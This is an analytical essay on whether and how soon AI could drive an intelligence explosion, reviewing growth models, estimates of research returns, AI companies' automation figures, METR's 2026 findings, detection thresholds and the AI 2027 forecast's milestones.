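The economist Robin Hanson drew a different lesson from the 2015 version, concluding in *Failed Singularity Model* that this model had failed. He pointed out that the data contradict four of its six predictions and that the best estimates put the elasticity below 1. He also noted that it was "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity" and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

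Nordhaus reads the two positive tests as evidence that a singularity is about a century away. But the rule that growth passes 20 percent when capital's share reaches 80 percent comes from the same model that the other tests count against. If the model is wrong, a rising capital share may be unrelated to a singularity, and the date of 2100 has no basis. Hanson's reading is more consistent. The tests are good evidence against one mechanism, but much weaker evidence about when another might produce a singularity.

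Tom Davidson has since proposed a candidate for the better model. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he considers whether the world economy could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. He explains past growth much as Kremer does and, like Alexander, thinks growth could accelerate again if AI can do people's work. His model predicts steady growth in rich countries until AI can replace people on a large scale, so the flat productivity figures that count against Nordhaus's model are not evidence against Davidson's.

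Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a related objection in *Are we approaching the singularity?*. One of them thought Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. This commenter still counted the results as evidence against an early singularity and, on economic arguments alone, thought the chance of one by 2100 was probably below 50 percent.

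### What the tests could miss

Productivity is a late signal even in Nordhaus's model, where growth takes about 70 years to become extraordinary. Capital's share of income is a better early signal because it rises from the start when the elasticity of substitution is above 1. In practice, productivity growth is delayed further because firms take time to adapt to new technology. They took decades to reorganize their factories around electric motors, and a company that buys AI tools today may spend years learning to use them.

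A second weakness is the assumption that machines replace people gradually, at a constant elasticity. Nordhaus explains why the elasticity might change. Going from two pilots to one doubles an aircraft's output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. Almost all the machines in his data needed people to run them, so the data show how well machines substitute for labour only when someone still has to be there. Nordhaus accepts that there is no reason for the elasticity to be constant. But a prediction that it will jump also needs evidence, which an estimate from 1948 to 2014 cannot provide.

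National statistics could also miss a change that begins inside a few firms. If companies that produce half a percent of national output doubled their productivity in a year, national productivity would rise by about half a percent, which is less than it often changes from one quarter to the next. If their research sped up tenfold but they had not yet sold anything new, the statistics might not change at all. Measurements inside AI companies would be a better way to detect that speedup.

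### What a negative result rules out

The negative results rule out, with some confidence, the claim that US economic growth was already accelerating by 2014 because computers were replacing labour. They also make it unlikely that the slow substitution of the previous decades would by itself have produced 20 percent growth before the second half of this century.

If substitution is gradual, the current level of capital's share still leaves some warning time. Even if the share began to rise by 4.7 points a year, ten times as fast as Nordhaus's trend, it would take seven years to go from 47 to 80 percent. Someone who accepts his model can therefore treat 20 percent growth as very unlikely before the early 2030s, and can check every year whether the share has started to rise that quickly.

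Nordhaus's model does not include an intelligence explosion that starts with AI research. The quarterly productivity figures also come out about five weeks after the quarter ends, and officials then revise them. If AI systems began to speed up their own development sharply this winter, last summer's figures would look the same as they do now. A negative result is therefore about as likely if such an explosion is coming as if it is not, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

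A positive result would be much stronger evidence than a negative one, provided it lasted. A single year near the 20 percent threshold would not be enough, because the US economy grew by almost 19 percent in 1942, when war production put idle workers and factories to use. No large economy has ever grown by more than 20 percent a year for several peacetime years, and hardly anyone who expects ordinary progress would predict such growth.

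## Estimates of whether AI research can accelerate itself

Nordhaus's tests leave out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automated research could set off such a feedback loop. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are automating their own research. Two weeks earlier, nine economists had calculated that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself. Both papers build on the same equation for research, and much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about people's part in the work.

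### The research equation

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to AI, it reads:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how research output rises with effort. Doubling effort doubles output if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling *A* halves the percentage rate at which the same team improves the software.

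With a fixed number of human researchers, *E* stays constant while *A* rises, so growth slows. Companies, including the chip makers studied by Bloom and colleagues, have avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers.

Now suppose that AI systems can do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes:

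growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Each improvement now adds researchers and also makes the next improvement harder to find. Growth accelerates if the returns ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and is exponential if *r* is exactly 1. If *r* is below 1, growth slows even though machines do all the work.

The philosopher Toby Ord goes through the same derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that *A* measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out any increase in intelligence. He therefore treats the result as something of a lower bound, since the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if AIs can do all of the research.

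### A worked example

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports Chan and colleagues' central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, *r* is about 1.39 and the exponent λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* raises its growth rate by 31 percent (2^0.39 ≈ 1.31).

Suppose *A* starts out growing at a rate that, if constant, would double it every 4.5 months. The first doubling takes 3.9 months because growth speeds up. The second takes 3.0 months and the third 2.3, each about 76 percent as long as the one before. In the equation, *A* becomes infinite after 16.65 months. The table compares this case with two lower values of λ, keeping β at 1.01.

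| Time taken, in months | λ = 1.40, r = 1.39 | λ = 1.01, r = 1 | λ = 0.80, r = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.3 | 4.5 | 8.7 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.3 | 4.5 | 18 |
| All ten doublings | 15.5 | 45 | 102 |

In the first column, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after 15 months. At that speed, researchers would make what was originally a year's progress in about five weeks. The Chinese journalist Dong Jing (2026) reports in *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* that Chan and colleagues give a similar figure of about a year and a half for reaching the tenfold speed.

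Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction of infinite progress. Ord explains one reason why it must break down. Progress can become infinite in finite time only if the time each round of the improvement loop takes, called the generation time, shrinks towards zero. But companies need time to train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay prevents the infinity in their model. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so a delay does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

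The date is also less certain than the threshold, because *r* determines only whether growth accelerates, while how fast it accelerates depends on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. As Ord notes, λ is normally at most 1 in Jones's equation, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.39, the model reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 17.

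### How economists estimate r

When software has improved at a steady rate for years, rising effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The equation then implies a simple formula:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It starts from an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two thirds each year, which means *A* triples. It assumes that research effort, including staff and the chips used for experiments, also triples each year, which gives an *r* of 1, exactly at the threshold.

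Small changes to the inputs can move *r* above or below 1. Other estimates they collected put the yearly improvement in software anywhere from 2.5-fold, for the first stage of training the largest models, to tenfold, for the whole process. If effort triples, *r* is 0.8 with the lower estimate and 2.1 with the higher one. If software improves threefold but effort only doubles, *r* is 1.6. AI companies publish little about their research spending, and information about the computing power used to train new models has been scarce since 2024.

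Economists have also looked at individual kinds of software. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used several statistical methods to estimate an *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Chan and colleagues drew on work by Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research run from about 1.2 to 1.9, according to Dong. All three are above 1, but *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, used a much wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6. One reader objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five AI company employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the numbers look better founded than they are.

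Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), expressed this uncertainty as a probability. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI both to take over a growing share of research tasks and to become cheaper to run on the tasks it already does. Fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. He ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities, and the acceleration occurred in 49 percent of the runs. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether it occurs. The 49 percent figure reflects what economists do not know, and it gives someone who already thought the odds were even no reason to change their estimate.

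### Computing power for experiments

All these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs computing power as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. Frontier AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues, in their summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, expect automation to add the equivalent of millions. If a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

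*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) contains the main reply. Better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more and more experiments. This argument holds if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the newest ones, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow.

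Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, as Nordhaus had done for labour and capital in the whole economy. They found that researchers could easily replace computing power when they counted all research computing power equally, but could hardly replace it at all when they allowed for the rising cost of experiments at the frontier. Cunningham's paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive.

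Data from four companies over ten years cannot provide much more than that, so *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for new tests. A company could give its teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

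Even if AI research begins to accelerate itself, the acceleration may stall at the steps of training that AI cannot improve, which is the bottleneck problem Thorstad raised. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so an AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work.

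More money could relieve some of these shortages. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds a second loop, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. This loop makes an explosion easier to reach, but it is slower because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres before the extra money can increase research.

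### What AI companies report

Several AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research they have automated. The table gives the main figures, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Dong.

| Measure | Reading | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
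| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Gain in productivity at Anthropic | About fourfold | Anthropic |
| Running time of OpenAI's agents | 3.1 workdays per human workday, mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months, to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gain in productivity among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers, in a survey by METR |

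The companies reported all the figures in the table themselves, and they benefit from looking advanced. Anthropic counts its AI model, Claude, as leading a piece of work if Claude completes it with only high-level human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figures are good evidence that AI does much more of the work than it did in 2025, but weaker evidence of how fast the research is going.

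If AI did 26 percent of the work and people moved to the other 74 percent without help from AI, output would rise by about 35 percent. OpenAI's figure counts the hours that its agents run, whether or not they produce anything useful. Li and colleagues add that OpenAI mentions more computing power as another possible cause of its increased research activity and says that human direction is still important. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that AI is speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic does not consider this step inevitable.

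Progress can also be measured by testing the finished models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate did not clearly change during those years of rapid automation. As of that month, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its own pace either.

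### Cunningham's calculation and Naam's

The example with an *r* of 1.39 assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the present loop, with people still in it, could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. For that they need to know how much research effort rises when software improves:

r × (percentage rise in research effort for each 1 percent rise in A) > 1

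The second number is 1 under full automation, but it is lower today because AI systems do only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it using the Epoch index. Past data suggest that software has to become about 15 percent more efficient to raise the index by one point. With an *r* of 1, the loop sustains itself only if a one-point gain makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that it makes research about 9 percent more productive, based on what engineers report about their own gains since coding agents appeared.

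The loop therefore has about 60 percent of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, or slightly over 80 percent if *r* is 1.39 rather than 1. But the 9 percent return depends on engineers' impressions. If they report a fourfold gain when the true gain is twofold, the true return is only half as large. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has been increasing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

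Cunningham and Whitfill work at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. In a note METR published about an earlier version of the paper (METR, 2026), they described the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and illustrates this with a chart based on Cunningham's model. He expects very rapid progress but no sudden jump to superintelligence. He warns that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

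A second method in Cunningham's paper can produce a gap as large as Naam's. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of a more capable AI researcher relative to having more of them. Estimates from 2023 put that relative value between 0.15 and 0.3. If companies spend a tenth of their research budget on running AI, a one-point gain on the index raises research productivity by only 1.5 to 3 percent, a tenth to a fifth of what is needed.

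However, nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it is changing quickly. At the higher value of 0.3, the loop would become strong enough once AI accounted for about half of the budget, but at 0.15 even the entire budget would not quite be enough. Naam's estimate may be fairly accurate for early 2026 but inaccurate for 2027.

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, said he was agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions. He also doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expected AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an explosion.

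### The estimate from November 2026

In November METR published a report on Anthropic, which had given METR's researchers unusual access to internal information. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected this result, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's surprise makes the result stronger evidence than if they had predicted it.

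The new estimate also changes how to interpret the steady slope of the Epoch index. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. This makes it harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, as Mowshowitz writes one could from public models alone. Some of the increase could be an artefact, because companies had unreleased models in earlier years too, and leaving those out makes the recent rise look steeper.

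A doubling is hard to reconcile with the upper end of Naam's range. The best public score on the Epoch index rose by about 17 points between August 2025 and September 2026. During that rise, a loop ten times too weak would have raised research effort by about 30 percent, and one five times too weak by about 70 percent. Ideas getting harder to find would have offset part of either gain. However, METR's range extends down to 1.3, so it does not rule out even the weaker loop.

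Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automated research as a plausible cause. In its filing for a public share offering, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

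The doubling does not show that the acceleration will compound. Anthropic also had more chips and was automating a rapidly growing share of its research. Either could raise the pace even if the feedback loop were too weak to continue without them. METR reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

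## How early an intelligence explosion could be detected

To judge whether the speedup METR found will last, an observer would need a measurement that distinguishes a self-sustaining explosion from a temporary acceleration while there is still time to respond. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a test that companies could run on records they already keep, such as power use, data and benchmark scores.

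### The elasticity test

Jafari and colleagues ask how the speed of improvement changes as capability rises. They estimate an elasticity, *p*, which is the percentage by which the speed rises for each 1 percent rise in capability. (Nordhaus's elasticity of substitution is a different quantity.) If *p* stays constant, capability *A* follows

dA/dt = a × A^p

where *a* is a constant. Suppose an AI system's score is rising by 5 points a month when it stands at 100. If it is rising by 10 points a month at 200, the elasticity is 1 and growth is exponential, at 5 percent a month throughout. If it is rising by 12 points a month at 200, the elasticity is log 2.4 / log 2, or 1.26. An elasticity that stays at 1.26 leads to a finite-time singularity, about 76 months after the score stood at 100. Under full automation, Jones's research equation gives an elasticity of 1 + λ − β.

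Improvement also needs electricity, memory and network bandwidth, and a shortage of any of these can keep a high elasticity from lasting. Jafari and colleagues therefore consider a singularity possible only if the elasticity is above 1 and no such limit applies. This improves on a bare prediction because they specify a quantity and a threshold in advance.

One version of the rule makes it too easy to certify that no singularity will occur. It requires only a suitable ceiling and data that fail to establish an elasticity above 1. An estimate of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.2 would meet the second condition, since the lower bound at the usual 5 percent level is 0.87. Poorer data would make the reassuring result more likely. A ceiling that meets the conditions of the theorem rules out a singularity whatever the result of the elasticity test.

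### What a finite record leaves open

According to the theorem behind the test, capability becomes infinite in finite time if the elasticity exceeds 1 by a fixed margin at *every* level above some starting point. No one can measure whether this condition holds, because a company can observe only the levels its systems have already passed. Ord showed that the unobserved levels matter, since whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve.

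The time to reach infinity is the sum of the times taken by each successive tenfold rise, and it is finite only if those times shrink fast enough. The table compares two curves that start at 10 and take equally long over their first two tenfold rises. One, Ord's example, grows at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, and the other grows at a rate proportional to a power of *A*.

| Months taken | Speed proportional to A log A | Speed proportional to A^1.23 |
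|---|---|---|
| First tenfold rise | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Third | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Fifth | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Tenth | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| All of them | No limit | 28.9 |

On the first curve, the number of zeros in *A* doubles every year. Capability reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three, but it never becomes infinite. The second curve becomes infinite after 29 months.

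Both curves are super-exponential, with an elasticity above 1 at every level. On the A log A curve, the elasticity averages 1.30 over the first tenfold rise and 1.18 over the second, and keeps falling towards 1 without reaching it. On the other curve, it is always 1.23. Measurements of AI capability are far too rough to tell the two curves apart.

Growth of the first kind could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, for example by learning from one another. Ord notes that Kurzweil, in 2003, also found *A* log *A* more plausible than a power of *A*, because it avoids infinity.

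Rising growth rates are not a reliable sign of a singularity either. Ord considers a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months. It would multiply about 1,300-fold in one year and three-trillion-fold in two, but would remain finite at every date. By contrast, a power-law curve growing at 10 percent a month after one month and 20 percent after two would become infinite after three.

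An elasticity below 1 does not rule out a singularity, because steeper growth later can make up for it. For instance, AI research might speed up only a little until machines can do the last few tasks that still need people.

Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. His objection concerns growth to infinity, but an intelligence explosion requires only a very large and rapid rise. A three-trillion-fold gain in two years would surely qualify. Ord also warns that a tenfold speedup could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve did not change.

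### Generation time

Growth equations treat improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in separate rounds, each lasting one generation time. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. If improvement were continuous, capability would become infinite within one round. In separate rounds, it grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million. This is very fast, but capability is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount.

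A finite-time singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and keep halving, they all fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per round adds up to infinity in that time. If the *n*th round instead takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, however fast the gains per round increase.

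Forecasters report doubling times more often than the length of each round of improvement, but doubling times cannot show whether the rounds are getting shorter. If each round brings a much larger gain than the last, capability can double faster and faster even though every round still takes six months.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

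He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have phases. Growth would accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. An observer in the accelerating phase would see super-exponential growth but could not tell from the curve alone how soon that phase would end.

Growth can still be very fast if each improvement takes a fixed time to start helping with research. Using Chan and Winter's central estimates of λ and β, Li and colleagues calculated that with a three-month delay, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

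### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Chalmers warned that a logarithmic scale can make an explosion disappear, and such a scale also changes the elasticity. If *A* grows exponentially, its elasticity is 1, but its logarithm rises by the same amount every month and has an elasticity of 0. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index's steady rise of 14 points a year gives an elasticity of 0, but the same progress measured on a scale that doubled with every ten index points would give 1.

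Jafari and colleagues' elasticity depends on how the benchmark results are scaled, although they claim that any rescaling that preserves the order of the results leaves it unchanged. Ord's logarithm preserves the order but changes the elasticity, and even moving the zero point changes it. For example, a score that grows by 5 percent a month has an elasticity of 1. Adding 10 points to every score raises the elasticity to 2 at the moment when the original score is 10. Jafari and colleagues fix the zero by setting capability to 0 on a reference date, but a different date would give a different elasticity.

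Whether a measure reaches infinity depends less on the scale, as Ord points out, because if *A* grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. The exception is when only one of two measures has an upper limit. His example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI system failed at 10 percent of its tasks and engineers reduced that rate by two percentage points a month, the failure rate would reach zero in five months, and the mean time between failures would grow without limit as that date approached.

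| Month | Tasks completed correctly | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola with an elasticity of 2, and it reaches infinity in month 5. But the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, and its reliability rose in equal steps.

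Ord applies this to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, which he considers somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests perfectly, however long the task, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. A time-horizon curve that rises towards infinity on a certain date is therefore weak evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen then. Ord also doubts that a longer time horizon would rapidly shorten the generation time.

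### What an ideal observer would need to see

An observer who already knew the form of the curve would avoid most of these difficulties. Li and colleagues calculated how soon such an observer could tell acceleration from steady growth. They used a version of the research equation in which improvements, which they call ideas, arrive one at a time at random moments. Each idea multiplies *A* by 1 + *h*, and ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to *A*^ε, where ε = λ − β. If ε is positive, each idea makes the next one likely to come sooner, and infinitely many arrive in a finite time.

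After a fixed number of ideas, the observer must choose between two explanations. Either the arrival rate has been constant from the start, or it has risen by the same percentage with every idea. The observer knows the starting rate and the size of the possible rise, and sees exactly when each idea arrives. The number of ideas needed is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε × log(1 + h)

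Here ℓ is the amount each idea adds to the natural logarithm of the arrival rate. The number *z* depends on the error rate the observer accepts, and is 1.645 if that rate is 5 percent for each kind of error.

Evidence builds up slowly at first because early waiting times are almost the same under both explanations. The expected difference grows with every idea, so the total evidence is roughly proportional to n³ℓ², which gives the powers in the formula. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many ideas to get the same evidence.

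If each idea improves the software by 10 percent and ε = 0.39, then ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372, and each idea raises the arrival rate by 3.8 percent. The two factors in the formula are 3.19 and 8.98, and their product is 28.6, so the observer needs about 29 ideas. The exact calculation gives 30, because the formula is an approximation that works best when ℓ is very small.

If the starting pace is the same as in the earlier worked example, a doubling every 4.5 months, the first idea takes 0.62 months on average. Each later wait is 3.6 percent shorter than the one before. All the waits add up to 17.0 months, and the first 30 take 11.4 months (the first 29 take 11.2). The observer therefore decides after about 11 months, with 5.6 months left.

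By that time, *A* has grown 17-fold and ideas arrive three times as fast as at the start. The arrival rate reaches double its starting value earlier, after about 19 ideas, or about eight and a half months. By the same formula, an ideal observer who had to decide then would still be wrong nearly one time in five.

Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts. The last column follows from the number and size of the ideas. Their other cases show that the size of an idea matters a great deal, but it has no direct counterpart in real data.

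| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Expected months until the decision | Expected months left | Growth of A by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 3.6-fold |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 17-fold |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 512-fold |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 100,000-fold |

An observer can recognize the acceleration with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small improvements, but only almost at the end if it consists of a few large leaps.

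Real observers would do worse. Someone who does not know the starting rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, although Li and colleagues have not proved this. In the 10 percent case, that would delay the decision to about month 14. If the size of the possible rise is also unknown, no fixed number of ideas is enough, because the acceleration could always be too small to detect with that number. The 5 percent error rate applies to a single decision, so repeating the test after every idea would produce more false alarms.

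Outsiders also cannot easily count ideas. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an AI model, and a day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The remaining 719 vary in importance, and outside mathematicians have not certified all of them. Even a perfect count would not show whether feedback from AI or extra chips had caused a rise in the number of ideas.

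### How much time would be left

Li and colleagues proved that in their model, uncertainty about the date of the explosion never shrinks relative to the time remaining, even for an observer who has correctly recognized the explosion and knows every parameter. After each idea, the process is a copy of the original running faster, so the remaining time is shorter but just as unpredictable in proportion to its length.

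With ideas of 10 percent, the expected time at the outset is 17.0 months, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 13.4 and 21.0. When the observer decides, the expected remaining time is 5.6 months, with a range of 4.4 to 6.9. Both ranges extend from about 21 percent below the expected time to about 24 percent above it.

This affects preparations that take a fixed time. Suppose each idea doubles *A*, and a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place. To have a 95 percent chance of finishing before the explosion, it must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the illustration, the doubling time is only 4.5 months at the outset, so a government that started then would have a 14 percent chance of not finishing in time.

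Not knowing the parameters precisely makes the date far less certain. Li and colleagues also considered a 90 percent range of 0.73 to 2.09 for the returns ratio *r*, taken from Chan and Winter's paper. A distribution chosen to match that range gives a 74 percent chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of *r* just above 1, where measurement is hardest.

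### Indicators that companies could report

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the later stage in which it learns from tasks with checkable answers. A fall from twelve months to eight and then five would show that the loop is getting faster, though not that the time will reach zero. Engineers can estimate how much shorter a training run could become. If generation times stayed flat for years while AI took over more of the research, any further acceleration would have to come from larger gains per round.

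*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measures that would help outsiders interpret a speedup. The table lists some of them, with the paper's assessment of how hard each would be for a company to collect.

| Indicator | What a change could reveal | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | Computing is replacing researchers | Fairly low |
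| Number of researchers | Progress continues with fewer people | Fairly low |
| Division of computing between uses | More computing goes to running AI researchers | Fairly low |
| How researchers spend their time | People move from doing research to checking it | Moderate |
| Randomized comparisons of people and AI | How much AI adds to research output | High |
| Reviews of how well oversight worked | More AI errors get past human checks | Highest |

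These indicators could help show whether a speedup comes from automation or from more staff and chips, which a capability score alone cannot show. They would not settle whether growth is heading for infinity. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that no single indicator tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together. For example, they would be more worried if AI made more high-stakes decisions while reviewers also found more defects in its work.

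They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up research on new capabilities. Two companies could report the same overall acceleration even though safety research was keeping pace with capabilities research at only one of them. They suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, with perhaps only industry-wide totals published.

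Anthropic and OpenAI already report some figures of this kind, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed values that would trigger limits on automation. Unless a company commits to such values in advance, it can respond to each new figure by slightly raising the level it considers dangerous.

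## AI 2027 as a forecast that can be graded

AI companies have avoided committing to numbers in advance, but some forecasters have. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story in which an invented company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on the "cancelled" singularity of 1960, rewrote the text to make it livelier. The forecasters made the story concrete so that people could check years later who had been right.

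### The chain of milestones

Much of the story depends on how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without.

| Due | Milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear but are unreliable | |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain trains a model that is great at helping with AI research | |
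| Early 2026 | AI automates much routine coding | 1.5 |
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI projects | |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs | 1.9 |
| January 2027 | AI is almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| November 2027 | AI vastly better than any human researcher | |
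| December 2027 | Superintelligence | |

The milestones for 2025 and 2026 are now due, and everything from the superhuman coder onwards is still to come.

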